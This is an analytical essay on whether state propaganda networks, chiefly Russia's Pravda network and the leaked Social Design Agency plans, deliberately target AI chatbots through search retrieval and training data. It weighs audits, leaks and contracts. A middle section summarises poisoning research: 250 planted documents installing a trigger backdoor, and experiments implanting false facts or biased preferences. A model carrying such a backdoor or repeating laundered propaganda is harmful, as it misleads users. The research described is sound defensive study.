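Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids. They doubt that the Pravda campaign does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that an operator looking for data voids would concentrate on niche topics.

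The operator's copying of everything is better evidence about intent than the citation pattern, because it is something the operator does. It makes a careful strategy based on data voids less likely. But nobody can predict every obscure question that users will ask, and copying everything is an easy way to have a page ready for many of them.

False stories can also create their own data voids. Lawfare, a publication on national security, describes how invented stories about Zelensky buying luxury property linked him to distinctive terms such as the "My Legacy" superyacht. Someone who searches for Zelensky and that yacht will mostly find pages that spread the story, at least until fact-checkers respond. Whoever invented the stories may have chosen such details with search engines or chatbots in mind, or equally because a named yacht makes a lie more convincing to people.

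The false claim that Volnoye had been captured has an even more ordinary origin. It came from the Russian Ministry of Defence, and the news agency TASS and the broadcaster Sputnik reported it. Armies have long announced victories that didn't happen, and Western media have little reason to report that a small town was not captured. The resulting data void led Mistral to repeat the claim in some of its answers, but there is little sign of a plan to target chatbots.

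NewsGuard itself used to attribute chatbots' errors to a lack of other sources. Gordon Crovitz, its co-chief executive, argued in the October 2024 commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news sources that AI models can access. Five months later, after the American Sunlight Project had published its theory of LLM grooming, the company described similar behaviour as infiltration. The two explanations are compatible, but an audit of answers could not have established infiltration.

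Data voids don't explain all the citations either. In the Latvian study, chatbots cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, and those answers were generally factual. Russian-language searches seem to turn up Russian state media even when plenty of other material is available.

### From effect to intent

NewsGuard wrote that it "has confirmed" a strategy of influencing AI models instead of human readers. Its audit shows that chatbots repeated false claims and sometimes cited the Pravda network, but this could happen even if the network's articles reached chatbots by accident.

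A source's large effect on chatbot answers is an unreliable sign that it was meant to influence chatbots. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the Pravda network supplied only 1% of citations to hostile sources, while Russia's openly official media and institutions dominated. If each affected answer had one citation to a hostile source, about one in 290 Russian-language answers would have cited the network. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to Russian state media under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). If a large effect were a sign of intent, these outlets would be stronger suspects than the Pravda network, even though they have human audiences and existed long before chatbots.

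A small effect doesn't rule out that the Pravda operators were targeting AI, since search rankings and developers' filters can defeat a real attempt. Suppose an audit would have a 50% chance of finding a noticeable effect if the operators were targeting AI, and a 40% chance if any effect were incidental. Finding one would multiply the odds of a real attempt by 1.25, and finding none would multiply them by 0.83. An analyst who initially put the probability of a real attempt at 50% would then raise it to 56% or lower it to 45%.

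A persistently small effect is slightly more informative. An operator who cared about chatbots and checked their answers would have a reason to change methods after a year or two of poor results, whereas a contractor with a quota of articles would not. The Pravda network has kept publishing at nearly the same rate, but its operators may have read NewsGuard's 33% figure and concluded that their methods were working.

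Demos tried to support its inference with evidence from the operation's own pages. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that 98% of the Foundation to Battle Injustice pages in the audit let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. He adds that the articles contain many statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution, all of which models mistake for authority. Chatbots cited the material through 437 different links spread across a group of sites, which made one source look like many.

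flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, objects that a standard WordPress plugin produces the setting that Demos relies on. The setting, max-snippet:-1, lets search engines show an excerpt of any length. According to the post, it is also present on Demos's own page about the report.

The objection is correct. The same setting is also in the source code of DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026) and European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026), and none of these publishers is likely to be grooming chatbots. A fake human rights group would need the statistics and invented sources to convince people.

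The blog's argument that the models may have reproduced the foundation's claims from training data is less persuasive. That could be true of some answers, but the hundreds of links suggest that much of the material came from web search.

### What the Latvian study can and cannot detect

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues came closer to testing intent because they compared answers across time, languages and countries. Latvia voted on 3 October 2026, and an operator who wanted to influence the election through chatbots would have needed the answers to change before then. A rise in hostile citations during the campaign would therefore have been suspicious, but the researchers found none. They concluded that the differences they saw came mainly from how AI assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference.

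How much the absence of a rise should change an analyst's mind depends on the kind of campaign. Suppose a campaign timed to an election and aimed at retrieval would have a 50% chance of causing a visible rise, and a rise would occur 10% of the time without one. The absence of a rise would then multiply the odds of such a campaign by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. For a slow campaign that publishes at a constant rate for years, the chance of a rise just before an election might be the same 10% as without a campaign. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the absence of a rise would not change the odds.

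The Pravda network looks more like the slow kind, since it publishes thousands of articles a day whether or not there is an election. The test would also miss an operation against training data, which could affect only later models, and a sudden burst of articles that search engines ignored.

At least one Russian operation was active in the region at the time. On 17 September, about two weeks before the vote, DFRLab reported that Storm-1516 was targeting the Baltic states. It said the operation was trying to undermine international trust in their ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. Flat citation rates therefore don't mean there was no campaign. Storm-1516 seems to have wanted an international audience, so chatbot answers to Latvian voters might not reflect its activity.

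Latvia may also have been a poor place to look for an influence operation. Jānis Sārts, who heads the centre that published the study, said in December 2026 that Latvia was no longer Russia's top priority for information operations. According to Daily Baltic, he thinks the focus has moved to larger allies, where the effects can be greater. A timing test in Germany or France might be more likely to detect an active operation.

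The researchers also found hostile-state sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election. A general tendency of Russian-language searches to find Russian sources could explain this more easily than a campaign designed for Latvia. The share was almost 14 percentage points higher for Latvia, which the researchers attribute to the country's Russian-language media. Those media reflect Moscow's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. That effort was intentional, but it was aimed at people and began well before chatbots.

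Sweden isn't a perfect control, because Russia has reasons to influence Swedish politics too. A campaign aimed at Russian speakers everywhere would raise the figures in both countries. Researchers could check by asking similar questions in Russian about an election in a country of little interest to Moscow. If the share of hostile sources were still around 20%, the case for a general retrieval bias would be much stronger.

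### Audits that would come closer to the operator

Auditors could improve on the timing test by using the operator's own publication dates. CheckFirst's archive records what the Pravda network published and when. Researchers could choose claims the network pushed heavily and similar claims it ignored, and ask chatbots about both every week. If answers changed only for the claims the network pushed, and only after it began pushing them, the network would be a plausible cause. This would be much stronger evidence of an effect than a single round of questions, but it wouldn't show why anyone published the articles.

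GDI tested the effect of removing the suspected sources by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim in both conditions, 10 of 34 in one and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from excluding the sites, but the claims may have reached Claude through other sites. If so, counting links to the listed sites would overstate their influence.

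A test of intent would need to measure how the operator reacts to chatbots. A developer could block different Pravda editions from its chatbot on randomly chosen dates, without announcing it, and watch whether the blocked editions soon moved to new domains or changed their pages. Ordinary search engines would still list the sites, so an operator who cared only about human readers would have no reason to respond. If an operator who monitored chatbots had a 0.4 probability of adapting within a month, and any other operator had a 0.05 probability of happening to make a similar change, then seeing the change would multiply the odds that the operator was monitoring chatbots by eight. Choosing the dates at random is important because, according to NewsGuard, the network keeps adding domains anyway.

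## Evidence from training data and poisoning experiments

Most chatbot audits measure what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. They can't show what propaganda does to a model during training, so researchers search training datasets for propaganda, or train models on chosen texts and compare the answers. The most thorough work so far, on China, suggests that state propaganda can make a model's answers more favorable to the state even when the propaganda wasn't meant to influence models.

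### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two collections of text that the Chinese state wrote or selected. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

They compared both collections with the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. Their software split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored how much two documents overlapped, from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match because menus and advertisements on web pages lower the score. More than 3.1 million documents matched, about 1.64% of the Chinese-language part.

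That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own domain. A fairer comparison also counts pages elsewhere that share text with Wikipedia, which reduces the ratio to 12. The share of documents that matched depended on the subject. It was between 3% and 24% for documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain, so most of the text had spread to other sites before the crawler found it.

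AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state texts, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it completed them with something close to the original. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on 2026 models and found much higher rates.

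### What the text did to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. They used three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese-language questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction.

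When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that any Chinese text would have had the same effect. But the model was trained on the propaganda last, and text used late in training tends to influence models more. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words.

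If state media influences commercial models too, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one from each language, translated into a single language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

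The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers in its language were to its rulers, compared with their answers in English. Messing's rerun on 2026 models, with 38 countries, gives a correlation of −0.89. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this result alone can't establish the cause. However, the pattern appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China in the same languages.

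### Influence without a plan

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind".

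The dates support them. The newest web collection in CulturaX is from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the matching text must have been online before chatbots had a mass audience. Chinese officials certainly meant to influence people with it, but their intended audience was newspaper readers and app users in China.

This is strong support for the incidental explanation as a general mechanism. In China, domestic propaganda seems to have produced, as a by-product, the effect that LLM grooming is said to seek. An investigator should therefore expect to find some Russian propaganda in a model even if no Russian operator has ever thought about AI, so finding it is nearly useless for telling a deliberate attempt from an incidental effect.

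*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, who wrote that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media "often with the primary purpose of infecting the AI models". That may be true of some outlets, but finding their text in models can't establish it, because text from Chinese party newspapers also ended up in models without the newspapers having that purpose.

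The Chinese case doesn't settle what the Pravda operators want, because Chinese newspapers have an obvious human audience and the Pravda sites have few visitors. It does reveal a problem with tracing the network's influence, since the Pravda sites mostly copy from outlets such as TASS and RIA Novosti. A model that repeats a TASS story could have learned it from TASS or from any site that copied it. Researchers could try to trace the network's own contribution by looking for its mistakes, such as the spelling "BRIKS" or the French minister called "The Column". A model that reproduced enough of these would probably have learned from the Pravda sites, although that wouldn't show why the sites exist.

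### State media in 114 languages

A larger dataset suggests that the Chinese case is not unusual. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a family of training datasets also built from Common Crawl. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but used a monitoring project's ratings to separate them from outlets under government editorial control.

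| Language | State media's share of web pages | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About one in ten Uyghur pages came from a controlled outlet. State media of all kinds supplied only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages, because there is so much other text in those languages.

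Li and colleagues' 0.2% for Chinese and Waight and colleagues' 1.64% measure different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own domains, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news domains, and those matches also come to about 0.2%. The agreement is partly luck because the datasets differ, but it shows how much a count of domains can miss.

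In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the first big increase, in 2016, to a surge in pages from controlled outlets, and the second, in 2024, to independent publishers opting out of crawling. The second increase required no action by the governments concerned, so the rise in share is not enough to show a campaign to fill the training data. All state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages throughout.

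The languages a network publishes in may help show whether it is targeting AI systems. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data. The Pravda network's Welsh, Basque and Galician editions seem to fit this strategy. But an operator using it would publish most in the languages with the least text, and the network's prolific US edition is in English, where each extra article has the least effect. Researchers could use CheckFirst's archive to compare every edition's output with the amount of web text in its language. If the network concentrated on scarce languages with few potential readers, that would be hard to explain by an interest in human audiences.

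A newer audit shows how hard it is to trace such effects to their causes. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had three current models rate statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (pro-Russian), their ratings averaged −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, where Russia has military ties. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as one possible explanation but didn't trace any text through training data. A more mundane possibility is that the models understand Sango poorly and give answers closer to the middle, which would look like sympathy for Russia on this scale.

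### State media in retrieval

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving state media affects a model's answers. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. When the models retrieved articles from one claimant's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments mostly publish for foreigners. It was weaker when the models could draw on the state media of all the claimants.

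This setup is close to an artificial data void, since the models could retrieve only state media. On the open web they would usually find other sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined how 13 open models choose between sources that disagree. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse the preference. The Pravda network's copying might therefore help its claims in retrieval, though the practice is older than chatbots that search the web.

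### What 250 documents did

Writers on LLM grooming often cite a result from a deliberate laboratory attack, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put a small number of malicious documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

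The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

Both behaviours are quite different from a view about a war. A trigger phrase is rare, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the malicious documents. This is probably why the number of clean documents mattered so little in the experiment, and the result gives no reason to expect the same for a contested political question. An article claiming that Ukraine started the war competes with a huge number of documents that contradict it. A propagandist also needs the effect to appear when people ask ordinary questions that contain no trigger.

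Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider has to get them past crawlers and filters. In its own account of the experiment, Anthropic describes getting documents into the training data as the attacker's main limitation. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

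### Experiments closer to belief

In some 2026 experiments, researchers tried to change what models say on a subject without using a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of comparisons without the planted text and in 63.7% with the smallest dose. After the model was trained to follow instructions as a chatbot does, the difference from a clean model shrank to 2.3 percentage points. A dose 100 times larger left a difference of only 2.6 points.

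The smallest dose is roughly 520,000 tokens (words or parts of words), slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those documents reliably made much larger models produce gibberish, but a similar amount of text barely changed the smaller model's preference between two companies, as measured after chatbot training. Without the poisoned text, the model had almost no preference, which should have made it easier to influence than a model trained on a wide range of text about a war.

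In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used real propaganda-like material. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting them. A model trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of these answers were to questions that did not mention arson.

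Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what a propagandist would want, but the false posts made up 1.76% of the further training data, several times the share of English web pages that come from all the world's state media. The results also varied between runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that training on a false fact may change a model's direct answers much more than its indirect use of that fact. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a game that required them to use the fact indirectly, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. An auditor who asks a chatbot one direct question could therefore overestimate how far propaganda has changed it.

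Researchers who want to implant a false fact thoroughly often use far more than 250 documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 generated documents per model to implant one false fact in each of 25 models. Fewer may be enough, but 10,000 is a more relevant benchmark for implanting a belief than the 250 used in the gibberish experiment.

### From feasibility to intent

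If an attack on training data can work, operators have more reason to try it. But operators act on what they believe, which may differ from what researchers have shown. A contractor who reads an alarming newspaper article could sincerely attempt an attack that has no chance of working. Another could never hear of an effective method that is available to them.

The Pravda network's foreign editions began publishing in June 2023, more than two years before the 250-document result appeared, so that result can't have motivated their launch. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already argued in early 2023 that poisoning web-scale training data was practical. An operator could have known of that work, but nothing public shows that TigerWeb or its customer did.

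Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of operators who believe such attacks work would attempt one, and nobody else would. If publicity raises the share of believers from 20% to 50%, the probability that any given operator is making a real attempt rises from 6% to 15%. That is a reasonable adjustment to the prior probability, but it applies equally to every operator who has seen the publicity, so it doesn't distinguish the Pravda network from the others.

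The same publicity makes performative attempts more likely. A contractor selling an AI campaign can now show the customer a paper from Anthropic and a British government institute, and only has to convince the customer. If real and performative attempts both become two and a half times as common, the odds between them stay the same.

An operator who had read about the 250-document experiment and believed it applied to propaganda would have little reason to publish millions of articles, as the Pravda network has. Such an operator would do better to place a few hundred where crawlers were sure to collect them.

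## Evidence from leaked plans, contracts and public statements

Operators sometimes state their aims in writing or in speeches. Such statements are more direct evidence of purpose than a count of articles, but people forge documents, and contractors promise results they don't know how to produce. Before relying on a plan or a statement, an analyst should find out whether it is genuine, who wrote it, whom it was meant to convince, and whether anyone acted on it. A genuine plan that nobody carried out can still be good evidence of intent.

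### The Social Design Agency files

Unknown hackers announced in spring 2026 that they had broken into the network of the Social Design Agency (SDA) and published many documents, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). This was the second big leak from the Moscow contractor, which also ran the Doppelgänger campaign. In Bloomberg's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

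Some of the plans are called "Project 2026". Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe a file that lists eight projects, some partly begun. They include a fake think tank, a database for monitoring nearly 10,000 influential social media accounts, and a scheme to make hundreds of videos for France. Most of this is aimed at people, and chatbots come up mainly in connection with copies of Wikipedia. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text, so the operators could fill a site with real articles and then alter the few they cared about.

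The German copy is called a "self-filling knowledge base", and a planning document dated 15 January 2026 gave its size as 200,000 pages. According to Baker and Bengani, the monthly goals included editing 100 articles with search engines in mind and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* reports that the German news site T-Online gave different monthly figures, with 500 articles edited by hand and 200 optimised for search engines. Nobody has explained the difference. Even at 500 a month, the staff would need 33 years to edit every page, so nearly all of the site would have to be ordinary copied text.

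A separate proposal for Armenia is dated 14 April 2026 in its metadata, less than eight weeks before the country's parliamentary election. Under the proposal, editors would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there. One goal was to make systems such as ChatGPT answer questions about politicians in line with Kremlin interests, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, which relays the findings of the Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform.

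| In the files | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|
| Screenshots of 42 websites in the operators' publishing software | Domain records show that the sites existed |
| A Wikipedia copy for Armenia | Three such sites, registered in January 2026 |
| 50,000 items for the Armenian project | Nothing; Media.am reports edited pages that already exist, JAMnews a goal of 50,000 cloned websites |
| A German copy with 200,000 pages | Nothing; the plan doesn't name the site |
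| Six AI platforms to "train" each month | Nothing |

### How reporters checked the files

Most of the documents have no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were genuine because of their content and style, which in some cases resembled SDA documents from 2024. Style is fairly weak evidence, because a forger could have studied the 2024 documents.

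The check of domain records is stronger, because a forger can fake a screenshot of a website but can't easily alter past records in someone else's archive. The domain name system translates a website's name into the numerical address of a server, and some companies archive these translations. Baker and Bengani used such an archive to look up the 42 sites in the screenshots. All had existed, and almost all had been at one Russian address that also appears in the leaked documents.

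This check confirms the screenshots better than the plans. It shows that the 42 sites were real and that whoever made the files knew about them, but not that the German planning document is genuine. Media.am considers the files most likely authentic but warns that someone could have mixed fakes in with real material.

Other parts of the leak make it hard to believe that the whole leak was forged. In September 2025, somebody left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and a Serbian court later convicted three men over it. The leak contains a report on the operation with previously unpublished photographs of the heads, taken before they were delivered. Thomas Rid, co-author of *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, told T-Online that he assumed the leak was genuine, given "the circumstances, the content, and the chronology".

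Baker and Bengani also searched for the Wikipedia copies and found spyurk.cyou, sevan.info and khachkar.info. The three sites shared a server address and contained Russian-language Wikipedia pages about Armenia. The page on the Armenian diaspora lacked the original's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted spyurk.cyou has an office there. News sites run by SNG-Media, which works with the SDA according to a leaked brochure, credited spyurk.cyou for images that were available elsewhere. The provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after the election.

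The evidence connecting the sites to the SDA is therefore good but circumstantial. Someone registered the sites about three months before the date in the proposal's metadata, which is a little odd. The metadata may show only when someone last saved the file, or the contractor may have started work before asking for money, which is a common way to sell a project.

### What "train" could mean

The German target of "training" six AI platforms a month is the clearest reference to AI in Bloomberg's account of the leak, but "training" could refer to several activities. The usual Russian verb for training a model, *obuchat*, is also an ordinary word for teaching a person.

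- Getting the edited articles into a developer's training data. A contractor can't do this to a monthly schedule, because developers decide when to collect text and when to train.
- Getting chatbots to retrieve the articles. Staff could put the same questions to six chatbots each month and revise the pages until they showed up in the answers.
- Teaching chatbots in conversation. Staff could paste in an article and tell the chatbot that its previous answer was wrong. This usually affects only that user's conversations, although some developers later train on what users write.
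- Training a model of the agency's own, for instance by adapting one that is free to download. That would do nothing to the chatbots Germans already use.

T-Online's account mentions ChatGPT, so the agency probably didn't mean its own model. The figure "six a month" fits retrieval or conversation better than training data. If the plan's author meant conversation, they may have sincerely been trying to change AI outputs but misunderstood how chatbots learn.

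It also matters that the target counts an activity. Staff could paste articles into six chatbots and report success whatever the chatbots said afterwards. The Armenian proposal has a more demanding target for human readers: 5,000 visitors a day within three months. A customer could check that with ordinary traffic statistics. (If the three months started on the date of the proposal, they would have ended five weeks after the election.)

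### A plan written for a funder

Contractors write proposals to get them approved, and the leak shows who approved them. Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Russian presidential administration, discusses funding in the chats under the name "Kristin Kiler". In July 2024 she wrote that "we're still waiting for the go-ahead from SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. Her message is evidence of how approval worked, but it concerned unspecified applications almost 18 months before the German plan and doesn't show that this project was approved.

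An author who wanted Zakharova's money had good reason to mention AI in early 2026, whether or not the agency could influence AI systems. But if Zakharova paid for the project because she wanted chatbots to favour Russia, her intent was real even if the agency was bluffing. If she started the project herself, the document may be closer to an order than a sales pitch. Laine and colleagues caution that many files have no clear author and could have come from the SDA, the presidential administration or somewhere else.

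Zakharova may have had other reasons to pay. According to one leaked message, one goal of this kind of work is to help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", and more campaigns around the world strengthen that image. A customer who thinks this way could value a campaign against chatbots for the attention it gets. But the message isn't specifically about the Wikipedia copies, and the plan to host the Armenian copy in Turkey suggests that its operators didn't want it attributed to Russia.

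The origin of the chats also limits what investigators can infer from missing documents. The research blog gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, concludes that someone very likely captured the chats from Zakharova's account. A customer's account would contain proposals and success stories but few of the contractor's working notes. Published reports on the leak mention detailed tracking of views and fact-checks, but no logs of chatbot answers. The hackers may have missed such logs, or the agency may not have started any, since the German plan was only three months old when the files ended.

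An attempt staged for the customer should also have produced some evidence, such as screenshots of chatbots repeating the agency's claims, but the published accounts include none. The lack of chatbot results therefore does little to distinguish a real attempt from a staged one. The three live sites don't help much more, because copying Wikipedia takes little effort and either kind of contractor would need something to show. As in the earlier invented example of a leaked plan, the stated aims for AI are mainly evidence against the incidental explanation, here for the German and Armenian projects.

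The claim that the SDA began targeting German chatbots depends on several things being true. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the German plan is genuine at 95%, the chance that a genuine plan was approved at 60%, and the chance that approved work on AI began at 70%. The chance that all three are true is about 40%. This estimate does not cover whether the work had any effect.

Summaries tend to skip the steps between a leaked plan and a demonstrated effect. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, states that Project 2026 created thousands of fake websites and that AI systems "are trained on biased data" as a result. Baker and Bengani reported plans, 42 confirmed sites and three Wikipedia copies, but they did not report any change in a chatbot's answers.

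### What Dougan told his audience in Moscow

The best-known public statement about influencing AI comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and has run networks of fake news sites there. In January 2025, he told an audience in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard cited the remark in its March 2025 report on the Pravda network and wrote that its chatbot audit had validated "Dougan's promise". The Decoder's article on the same network, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, also includes a remark that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI.

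NewsGuard described the event as a conference of Russian officials. *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, a more detailed account by gnidaproject, describes what sounds like a smaller event, a round table that the "EEU Civic Chamber" and the International Union of Free Journalists organised on 27 January at the Moscow House of Nationalities. The other participants it names work in media, though officials may also have attended. The audience matters because a briefing to officials could reflect state policy, while a talk to media managers could just be an attempt to find work.

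Dougan's speech seems to have been partly a business pitch, and gnidaproject described it as "almost like" one. He boasted of more than 150 sites with 40 million readers and a home server that produced almost 90,000 articles a month, then complained about his small budget and lack of success working with Russian media. At the end, a director of the broadcaster TV BRICS expressed interest in the technology. This fits the performative explanation well, though someone who really wanted to change AI would also need a budget.

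Two days after the talk, someone registered 35 domains within minutes of each other, most with names resembling American local news outlets. gnidaproject attributes them to Dougan. It isn't clear whether the TV BRICS director or anyone else at the table had paid for them. The new sites carried a smear against the journalist Catherine Belton and a story about Ukraine selling donated weapons. Telegram posts linked to the smear, and the weapons story promoted a podcast clip. These campaigns were at least partly meant for people, even if Dougan also hoped to influence chatbots.

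Using the speech as evidence is somewhat circular. Dougan listed among his achievements that stories from the fake sites had already turned up in chatbots, which NewsGuard had discovered earlier. He was also proud of NewsGuard's "Disinformer of the Year" award. NewsGuard then quoted the speech to help explain the Pravda network. Part of what looks like an operator's independent confession may therefore be Dougan repeating what he had read of NewsGuard's own finding.

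These accounts don't show that Dougan is an operator of the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* attributes CopyCop to Dougan but the Pravda network to TigerWeb. The American Sunlight Project found that the Pravda sites had spread CopyCop content, but they copy from many pro-Russian sources and can do so without permission. Dougan could have used "we" to mean the people in the room, Russia in general, or no particular group.

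### From one operator to another

The speech and the SDA plans show that people who work for the Russian state, or would like to, had thought about influencing chatbots by 2025 and 2026. This raises the prior probability that other Russian operators are targeting chatbots a little, but it doesn't replace evidence about those operators. For example, suppose the chance that some Russian propagandist would have boasted by early 2025 about changing AI was 60% if TigerWeb's customer was targeting chatbots, and 50% if it wasn't. The boast would then multiply the odds that the customer was targeting chatbots by 1.2.

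The inference would be stronger if both projects had the same customer. If Zakharova's office were also paying TigerWeb, that office's interest in AI would be relevant to both. Neither Baker and Bengani nor Laine and colleagues report such a link. The link would also have to cover the right period, because one proven only for 2026 couldn't show why someone launched the Pravda network's foreign editions about two and a half years before the German plan.

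### A contract that states the aim

A contract and a statement from the contractor show the intent behind one campaign run for Israel. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered as an agent working for Israel under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires such agents to file their contracts with the Justice Department. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes the contract as promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* quotes the same clause, and Parscale confirmed to the paper that the sites were meant to influence search engines and chatbots.

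This evidence does well on the tests that are hard to meet in the SDA case. The agent signs the filing under penalty of law, so there is little doubt about its authenticity or authorship. The customer agreed to the contract and paid, so it was more than a proposal, and the company built the sites.

The work aimed at AI systems was only part of a larger campaign. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that the original $6 million contract also required at least 100 pieces of content a month, 5,000 variants of those pieces, and 50 million paid advertising impressions. Four-fifths of the content was for young people on platforms such as TikTok. The Intercept (2026) found that one subcontractor was running a mass texting campaign.

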